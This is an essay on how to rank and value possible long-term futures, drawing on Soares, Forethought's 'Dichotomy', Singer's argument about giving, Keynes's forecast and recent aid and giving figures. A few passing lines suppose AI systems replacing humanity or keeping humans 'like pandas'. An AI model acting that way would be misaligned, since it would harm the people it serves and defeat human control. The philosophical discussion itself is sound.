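Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and his editor and collaborator Rob Bensinger have sorted futures into seven classes. Soares uses these classes to compare futures shaped by humans, aliens and machines. "Reachable space" here means everything we could get to before cosmic expansion or an alien civilization's defended borders stopped us.

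| Class | Definition | What sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | Achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value | Share of potential |
| Weak utopia | Loses more than 5%, but is at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious civilizations of merely human minds | Quality of life, at full scale |
| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling reachable space with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | Quality of life, at full scale |
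| Conscious meh | Worse than that, but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience | Empty space |
| Unconscious meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | Empty space |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space, but not as bad as a strong dystopia | Empty space and the physical limit |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | The physical limit |

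The top class starts at 95% of what was possible, while the next two are defined by particular kinds of life, so the percentages they cover depend on the judge's values. If civilizations of merely human minds would achieve 0.1% of what was possible, weak utopias range from 0.1% to just under 95% and can differ in value by a factor of nearly a thousand. If such civilizations would achieve 97%, no future counts as a weak utopia, and one that achieves 94% is only "pretty good".

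The scale's standard for each person is fixed at a life as good as a fairly happy one in 2022, but the scale multiplies that life across all of reachable space, so the total standard rises with the size of the universe. On a linear view, common-sense utopia is worth far less than $10^{22}$ stars' worth of ordinary happy people and counts as "conscious meh", though it could be a strong utopia on a view with a low enough ceiling on value.

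That makes "meh" a strange name for a society in which everyone is wonderfully happy. The scale does distinguish whether a future is good from how much of its potential it achieves, because futures count as good or bad by comparison with empty space. But it has no threshold for acceptability. Soares says that a future in which humans never built superintelligent machines would be a huge tragedy compared with how good things could get, though he expects that unaided humans who survived and kept room to expand would eventually fill many stars with fun.

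### Are there only two kinds of future?

Nobody would need to decide how much is enough if every future were either close to the best or close to worthless. Forethought uses the name Dichotomy for a more exact version of this condition, in which nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one around zero and one around some very high value, and nothing we do can move an outcome out of both. Bostrom has suggested that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall into two such groups. He also proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

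*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three arguments for Dichotomy. One is that good civilizations improve until they are nearly perfect, so any society decent enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will end up achieving 90%, just as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could make the world almost anything from very bad to very good. He could ignore the moral truth or avoid learning it. Great wealth wouldn't necessarily help, because people may want to be richer than everyone else. Each of them would be satisfied on reaching first place, but they can't all reach it, so as a group they would always want more.

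Another argument is that value has a ceiling and most surviving civilizations would get close to it. The ceiling would have to be low enough for them to approach, but well above where we are now, or there would be little to gain from a long future. *Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that badness has no matching floor. Suppose our solar system is about to fill with beings who will suffer terribly for a very long time. A machine could painlessly end everything before the suffering starts, but it might instead make the hell ten times as large. If that would be ten times as bad, we should use the machine only if the chance of enlarging the hell is below 10%. That seems at least fairly plausible, and it means that bad futures can differ enormously in value, so even with a low ceiling on goodness, futures wouldn't fall into just two clusters.

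The third argument is that the best use of resources is over a thousand times as good as nearly all other likely uses, so any civilization that chooses another use achieves almost nothing by comparison. Forethought notes that this depends on how good the likely uses are. Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but people can aim for the good ones, just as aeroplane builders aim for arrangements that fly.

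The evidence on whether pleasure has diminishing returns is thin and mixed. Our senses respond roughly to the logarithm of a stimulus, so doubling a light's energy makes it look much less than twice as bright, and pleasure may behave in the same way. But even if this is true within each kind of pleasure, some kinds could be vastly better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and still be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

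*Beyond Existential Risk* also asks readers to compare ten years as good as the best moments of their lives with three days of the best experience possible, followed by years that are neither good nor bad. Three days is roughly a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than roughly a thousand times as good as the best they have had. But they are judging an experience they have never had. Evolution made agony far easier for humans to reach than rapture, perhaps because an animal can lose much more in a minute than it can gain, and other kinds of mind might be built differently. Forethought ends up agnostic, which seems right.

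Even if the best use is a thousand times better, Dichotomy can still fail, because different groups may control different parts of space. If a third of all galaxies go to people who choose the best use and the rest are wasted, the future achieves a third of the possible value. The share could be any other fraction, and slightly increasing the influence of people with better values before settlement will slightly raise it. This is the strongest argument in the essay because it needs no theory of pleasure and assumes only that no single group controls all of space.

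The essay also argues that we should be unsure whether Dichotomy is true. If there is a 60% chance that futures fall into two clusters and a 40% chance that they are spread evenly in between, much of the probability lies between the clusters. Someone could object that the best futures are far better if Dichotomy is true, so those cases should dominate our decisions. Forethought replies that this reasoning has no stopping point. If a view deserves extra weight because the best use is 1,000 times better on it, a view on which the best use is 100,000 times better deserves more still, and one on which it is 10 billion times better would soon outweigh both.

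Dichotomy is also less informative about how people live than it seems. On a linear view, common-sense utopia, the future in which an AI keeps humans like pandas, and an empty universe all fall in the cluster around zero. Grouping them together may help someone choose a strategy, but it isn't a basis for deciding which of those futures to accept.

### Making survival likelier or making surviving futures better

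The verdict on common-sense utopia makes a large difference to what someone should work on. Forethought divides the benefit of any action into two parts. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if we do, with values measured from catastrophe. Subscript $b$ marks what happens if we do nothing useful, and $x$ marks what happens if we act. The gain is

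$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making surviving futures better.

Suppose terrorists could soon make weapons that would kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural diversity and tighten control over citizens, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If the future would be worth 100 units should humanity survive without the government, removing the risk adds 1 unit and the lower value subtracts 5, for a net loss of 4. Under Maxipok, the government would still be the better choice, because that rule counts only the reduction in risk. The government would be worth having if it removed a risk above 5%.

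Suppose that without further effort we have a 90% chance of surviving, and that survival leads to common-sense utopia. A donor can either raise the chance of survival to 91%, or leave it at 90% and give the survivors a 1% chance of reaching the best feasible future instead of the utopia. The best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0.

| Gain in expected value | Utopia worth 80% of the best | Utopia worth $10^{-22}$ of the best |
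|---|---|---|
| Raise survival from 90% to 91% | 0.0080 | $10^{-24}$ |
| Add a 1% chance of the best future | 0.0018 | 0.0090 |

An easygoing donor gets more than four times as much value from improving the odds of survival as from the other project, but a donor with a linear view gets almost nothing from it. A donor would be indifferent between the two projects if they valued the utopia at about 47% of the best outcome.

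A satisficing donor might say that she has no duty to fund the second project because the utopia is good enough. Even if she is right, she still has to choose where to send money she has already decided to give. If both projects cost her the same, by Chappell's reasoning she should choose the one that does more good. To compare them, she needs to know how much better the best future would be than the utopia.

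Someone might also doubt that the second project can work, because empires fall, values change, and nothing short of extinction has a permanent effect. Forethought answers that anyone who believes this shouldn't follow Maxipok either, since supposedly permanent dictatorships would also end. They should care only about keeping some civilization alive, and they could ignore the danger of AI replacing humanity, because the machines would continue civilization.

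*Beyond Existential Risk* also gives reasons to expect some changes to last. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by checking their goals against stored copies of themselves, and groups that settled different parts of space might be able to hold them forever. A dictator might start with only ten years in power, use them to secure another twenty, and by then have the machines to stay permanently. The essay puts the chance of such a lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. That comparison is a judgment, but the essay's practical suggestions don't depend on its being exact. They include making major treaties expire unless governments renew them and temporarily banning claims to resources in space, which would leave later generations free to do better.

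A reader of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essays suggested to Moorhouse that if we will probably miss the best futures anyway, it might be wiser to improve the ordinary ones than to keep aiming for the best. Moorhouse agreed that pursuing the best future could go badly wrong, for example if people handed all power to one group and hoped that it would choose well. He also said that the plan with the highest expected value isn't necessarily the right one. He hopes that the two aims will usually recommend similar things, since concentrated power looks bad for both. The reader pointed out that they can also conflict, because improving an ordinary future may lead away from the best one. For example, a permanent world government could end war but prevent its citizens' values from changing.

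## Judging people by their means, with the present as a test

One doctor runs a modern hospital where 980 of every 1,000 patients survive. With ordinary diligence she could save 995, but she spends her afternoons playing golf. Another doctor runs a medical tent during a famine, where 600 of his 1,000 patients survive. Under anyone else, only 400 would have. Nearly everyone would rather be a patient in the hospital but would think better of the doctor in the tent.

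People can therefore deserve a low mark in a good world and a high mark in a poor one. The hospital doctor gets no credit for drugs others invented, and the tent doctor gets no blame for the famine. Similarly, the descendants in the running example produce 200 times as much value as their ancestors, but they inherited the wealth that made this easy. Whether they deserve a low mark depends on whether they had a duty to do more with it.

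### Do greater means bring greater duties?

The best-known argument that they do comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes. Singer thinks people in rich countries are in much the same position every day. His argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
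2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People with money to spare can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money away.

Hardly anyone denies the first premise, and the third depends on how well aid works. Most of the dispute is about the second. Singer holds that this premise applies however far away the child is and however many other people could help.

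Singer's premises together imply that duties grow with wealth, though he doesn't assume this. A richer person can prevent more harm and sacrifices less that matters with each gift. Giving up 5 units would take half of the ancestors' surplus but only 1/20,000 of the descendants'.

Singer's argument is about preventing harm. It applies fully if some of the descendants live in misery while the rest grind asteroids, but if all of them are already happy, there is no harm to prevent. A duty to fill more galaxies with happy people would need the further premise that we ought to create good as well as prevent harm, and many people who accept Singer's argument would reject that premise.

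Critics often object that the second premise demands too much. Taken literally, it requires someone to keep giving until another gift would hurt her about as much as it helped the recipient, which could leave her nearly as poor as the people she is helping. Singer also offers a weaker premise, which requires her to give up only things that have no moral significance, such as fashionable clothes. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues instead that nobody has to do more than her fair share, meaning what she would have to do if everyone else did their part. But suppose ten children are drowning, and nine of the ten adults nearby walk away. It is hard to believe that the tenth is allowed to save one child and then go home if saving another would take only a few more minutes in the water.

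Whatever the right limit is, it protects the poor much better than the rich. A family that gives away a tenth of a small income may have to do without heating. People with thousands of times our resources could probably end all extreme poverty without noticing the cost, so they could hardly complain that a duty to do so was too demanding.

Another objection relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody in 1800 had a duty to give sick children penicillin, because nobody had any. The principle supports the idea that duties depend on means, but it is harder to apply to groups. A citizen who wants her country to triple its foreign aid can't do that by herself. She can vote, campaign and give away her own money, so we can fairly blame her only for not doing those things. Many citizens may therefore deserve a high mark even if their country deserves a low one.

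People may also not know what they ought to do. A doctor in 1800 could have saved many patients by washing his hands, but he had no reason to think it would help. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis found that handwashing sharply reduced deaths in a Vienna maternity ward, and colleagues who ignored his results had less of an excuse.

Ignorance about what is good is a more controversial excuse. A slaveholder might have seen every day how much his slaves suffered and still sincerely believed that he was entitled to own them. The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that someone like this is to blame only if his ignorance is his own fault, but Elizabeth Harman thinks that false moral beliefs don't excuse people who act on them. Even if Rosen is right, rich people have less of an excuse than poor people, because they have more time and money to find out whether they are wrong. The descendants who love their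 sphere contest might be blameless if they have thought hard about whether it matters, but not if they have never considered it.

### Keynes's forecast

We can apply this standard now, because many people alive today are the rich descendants of much poorer people. Early in the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a century. He thought people would still want some work to feel content, but that three hours a day, or fifteen hours a week, would be enough for most of them.

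Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, such as hunger, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above others. He thought people would soon meet their absolute needs and turn to other things, but conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth.

Keynes also expected morality to change as people grew richer. Once most people had enough, they would see the love of money for its own sake as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity". Their duties to their neighbours would change too, because it would still be reasonable to pursue wealth for people who needed it after it had stopped being reasonable to do so for oneself. Singer took a similar view four decades later.

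Keynes was right about growth, although his forecast assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, and the century brought both. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compares the forecast with British records:

| | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per person (1931 = 100) | 100 | 515 | 400 to 800 |
| Men's paid work, hours per year | 2,500 | 1,840 | 780 |
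| Lifetime waking hours outside paid work, for a man aged 20 | 169,152 | 267,959 | 258,720 |
| The same, as a share of his waking hours | 61.5% | 77.2% | 88.0% |

Keynes made no forecast about whole lifetimes, so Crafts calculated the last two figures in the right-hand column from a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and 1930s experts' forecasts of life expectancy. Those experts didn't foresee how long old people would live. A man of 20 could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011.

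The result is a small real-world example of the conflict between amount and share. British men have more hours outside paid work than Keynes would have predicted, but those hours make up a smaller share of their lives. Some of the extra time isn't leisure, because men now do far more housework. Crafts estimates that lifetime leisure rose by 42%, whereas Keynes would probably have expected a rise of about 57%.

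In the United States, output per person has grown even faster. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found it on track for an eightfold rise. The average American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. It then stopped falling and was still 38.5 hours in 2012.

### Why people kept working

Friedman's main explanation is that most Americans got richer more slowly than the country as a whole. Between 1947 and 1973, the median family's income grew by 2.8% a year after inflation. From 1973 it grew by only 0.3% a year, enough to raise it by about a third over a century. This slowdown began around the time the working week stopped shrinking. A growing share of output also went to things that don't raise anyone's standard of living in the usual sense. Between 1929 and 2013, the share needed to replace worn-out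 and obsolete equipment rose from just under 10% to just under 16%, and military spending took about another 4%.

If stagnant incomes fully explained why people still work long hours, those whose incomes grew quickly should have cut their hours the most. British time diaries show the opposite. According to Crafts, paid work among the least educated men fell from 356 minutes a day in 1974 to 318 in 2014, while among highly educated men, who tend to earn more, it rose from 320 to 332. The American pattern may differ, but stagnant incomes seem unlikely to explain why successful lawyers work so late.

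Crafts adds that people have to pay for their long retirements. A man who expects to live 18 years after 65 needs about 1.6 times as much saved as one who expects 11, so he has a reason to keep working full-time in his forties. Other economists point out that higher wages make free time more expensive. An afternoon off costs £40 in lost pay at £10 an hour and £200 at £50 an hour. New products also create new wants, and advertising may strengthen them.

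Competition for status is another explanation. In a survey of the responses to Keynes that Pecchi and Piga collected in *Revisiting Keynes*, Crafts lists the idea that people keep spending more to keep up with others or outdo them. Suppose ten colleagues want one promotion, and their boss will give it to whoever works the longest hours. All of them stay until nine. If they all went home at five, one of them would still get the promotion, and everyone would see more of their children. But anyone who leaves at five while the others stay will lose. Their extra hours are a milder version of the arms race among the descendants, because losing means missing a promotion rather than dying.

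Status probably matters, but nobody quoted here measures how much of the gap it explains. People also cared about status between 1830 and 1970, when the American working week fell by 30 hours. Friedman objects similarly to explanations based on social convention, asking why conventions flexible enough to allow that fall should have become rigid in the 1970s.

Working hours show that people turned less of their new wealth into free time than Keynes expected, but this doesn't prove that they wasted their chances. A nurse who works 35 hours a week instead of 15 may do far more good in the extra 20 than she would by watching television. To judge people, we also have to look at what they did with the rest of that wealth.

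### How much rich people give away

Foreign aid goes more directly to the people Singer had in mind. According to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, its 34 main donors gave \$174.3 billion in official aid in 2025. This was 0.26% of their combined national income, down from 0.34% in 2024. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1%, the largest annual drop on record, to its 2015 level. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%.

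The donors didn't cut aid because they had become poorer. OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) sets changes in aid beside economic growth:

| | Change in aid | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +4.0% | −4.1% |
| 2022 | +16.8% | +3.3% |
| 2024 | −6.1% | +1.8% |
| 2025 | −23.1% | +1.7% |

In the first year of the pandemic, aid rose while economies shrank. It rose sharply when Russia invaded Ukraine, then fell while economies grew. Over these few years, political decisions seem to have mattered much more than means. The OECD expects aid to fall another 5.8% in 2026.

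The United Nations' target for foreign aid is 0.7% of national income. Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded it in 2025, with Norway highest at 1.03%. If all the donors had met the target, they would have given roughly \$300 billion more. Norwegians aren't noticeably worse off for giving this much, so other rich countries can't easily say that the target is too demanding or that they can't reach it. They can't plead ignorance either, since everyone knows that children die of preventable diseases. Most rich countries therefore deserve a low mark even by Singer's weaker premise, provided that the extra money would do a reasonable amount of good.

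Americans give much more through charities. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) reports a 3% rise after inflation. That total is about 2% of a roughly \$31 trillion economy. The share was 2.1% in 2017, according to Giving USA (2018). Nonprofit Quarterly says it has stayed near 2% for five decades and is higher than in any other country. The economist John List told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that donations had grown since the 1970s mainly because incomes had grown, not because donors were giving a larger share.

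Individual giving has recently lagged behind incomes. *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends* (Uchida, 2026) puts it at about 1.7% of disposable income, down from peaks of 2.4% in 2000 and 2005. Large gifts from foundations and estates have helped keep total giving up.

Comparisons between countries make the rich look less generous. A survey by the Charities Aid Foundation (2025) found that people in low-income countries gave away 1.45% of their income on average, compared with 0.7% in high-income ones. Its *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026) found a similar gap between Africa, at 1.6%, and Europe, at 0.6%. People in rich countries still give more money, just as the descendants spend more than their ancestors on valued ends while devoting a smaller share to them. But these figures are self-reported and include help given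 directly to people in need. In a country without unemployment benefits, a man may support his unemployed brother himself, and the survey counts that as giving. It doesn't count the taxes he would pay to fund good benefits in another country.

### What the figures for aid and giving leave out

Public spending is by far the largest omission. Governments in rich countries now spend roughly a fifth of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes, up from a few per cent at most when Keynes wrote. Much of this is insurance that people buy for themselves through taxes, so it is weak evidence of generosity. But whatever taxpayers' motives, the money pays for things people value, such as hip operations that let them walk without pain, so any measure of how much of a society's surplus goes to valued ends should include it.

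These statistics also leave out family care, such as a woman spending her evenings looking after her father or a man cooking for his children. Crafts estimates that in 1931 a British man of 20 could expect to do about 12,000 hours of unpaid work at home over his lifetime, compared with about 44,000 in 2011. Some of the increase replaced work that women used to do, so total hours rose by less than men's hours did. He cites American figures showing that men's housework rose by about six hours a week between 1930 and 1970, while women's fell by nearly seven.

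Research can do more good than aid or charity, because one discovery can help everyone who comes later. The salary of a scientist who develops a malaria vaccine usually doesn't count as either.

The figures can also make people look too generous. About 13% of official aid in 2025 paid for refugees inside the donor countries, which may be money well spent but doesn't reach anyone in a poor country. Nearly a quarter of American donations go to religious organisations, which an atheist may not count as a valued end, and only about 5% go to international causes. The percentages therefore don't measure the valued share of our surplus. They are more useful as a rough measure of how little we do for strangers, especially those abroad.

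### Is the present a moral catastrophe?

Some philosophers accuse us of something much worse than stinginess. In "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe" (2015), Evan Williams argues that we are probably guilty of some enormous wrong without knowing it.

One of his arguments is an induction from history. Nearly every past society did things that we now find horrifying, and most of its members thought they were decent people. It would be surprising if ours were the first exception. Williams also argues that there are many different ways to be catastrophically wrong, for example about animals, prisoners, foreigners or future generations. Even if each possibility is unlikely, we probably haven't avoided them all. With ten independent possibilities, each with a 10% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is

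$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

The possibilities aren't really independent, since a society that is careless about the suffering of one group may be careless about others. If all ten were either true or false together, the chance would be only 10%. But Williams doesn't need a precise figure, because even a small chance of an enormous wrong is a good reason to look for it, and a society with a large surplus has little excuse for not trying. He thinks we should spend heavily on the search and keep our institutions flexible enough to change course if we find such a wrong.

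Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments or rigid castes. Often even the victims didn't see clearly that these were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame prevailing moral beliefs rather than lack of resources, which suggests that wealth alone won't prevent similar wrongs in the future.

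In discussing the present, they emphasise poverty and above all factory farming, which forces tens of billions of animals a year to live in misery. They also list catastrophes that people with other moral views would see. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith, and environmentalists see the destruction of species and ecosystems. The list is evidence that many people believe the world has gone badly wrong, but not that they are right. Many of these views contradict each other, and a liberal may see progress in something a religious conservative considers a catastrophe. The case from poverty and animals is much stronger, because it relies only on the premise that severe suffering is bad.

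The opposing case starts from how much human life has improved. By rough historical estimates, more than two in five children died before age five in 1800, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five today. About one adult in eight could read two centuries ago, and nearly seven in eight can now. In Britain, Crafts reports, a boy's life expectancy at birth rose from 58.7 years in 1931 to 79 in 2011. Wealth contributed to these gains, but so did people's decisions to spend some of their surplus on sewers, schools and childhood vaccination, which most judges would consider excellent uses of it.

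Both sides can be right, since a world where far fewer children die than in 1800 can still be one where millions die because they lack cheap medicine. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the harm from animal farming may cancel most or all of the gains to human wellbeing, so that the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. On this point the two sides disagree about amounts. Suppose 8 billion people have each gained one unit of wellbeing, and 40 billion farmed animals suffer. The suffering cancels the whole human gain if each animal's life is a fifth of a unit worse than no life at all. How plausible that seems depends on how intensely one thinks a chicken can suffer, and nobody knows how to measure that well enough to settle the question.

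If the animals do matter this much, we are like the doctor in the hospital, except that some of what we do instead of helping also causes harm. Ignorance can reduce our blame, but it is a weak excuse here because most people who eat factory-farmed meat could easily find out how the animals live, and many would rather not.

### What one case of enrichment can tell us

Keynes tried to learn from a small sample. He called the rich of his day our "advance guard", spying out the promised land for everyone else, and thought most of them had failed disastrously to find a good way to live. He still expected the rest of us to do better with more experience. We now have a much larger sample of comfortable people, but in some ways it is still a single case, because rich countries trade with one another, copy one another's laws, and their people watch the same films. If thirty of these countries give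 little aid, they are not thirty independent experiments.

Our incomes also rose only fivefold or eightfold, while the descendants might have thousands of times our resources. Suppose people in the Charities Aid Foundation's high-income countries earn 20 times as much as people in its low-income ones. If the share of income that people give kept falling at the same rate as incomes rose, a further thousandfold rise would cut it from 0.7% to about 0.13%, although the amount given would still grow nearly 190-fold. If the share instead stayed flat, as it has in the United States, giving would grow a thousandfold. And if people eventually ran out of things to want for themselves, they might give away almost everything. A fivefold rise in income is too small to show which of these would happen.

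Our own behavior is some evidence against the most hopeful answer. Hundreds of millions of people now have more than enough to eat, good medical care and warm houses, and most of them give away a percent or two. If relative needs are as insatiable as Keynes feared, a thousandfold rise in wealth might not change that. But our descendants may differ from us in ways that matter more than wealth, including how long they live, how they govern themselves and whether they can change their own desires. Keynes forecast our wealth fairly accurately but was badly wrong about the working week, even though he was looking only a hundred years ahead, at people much like himself.
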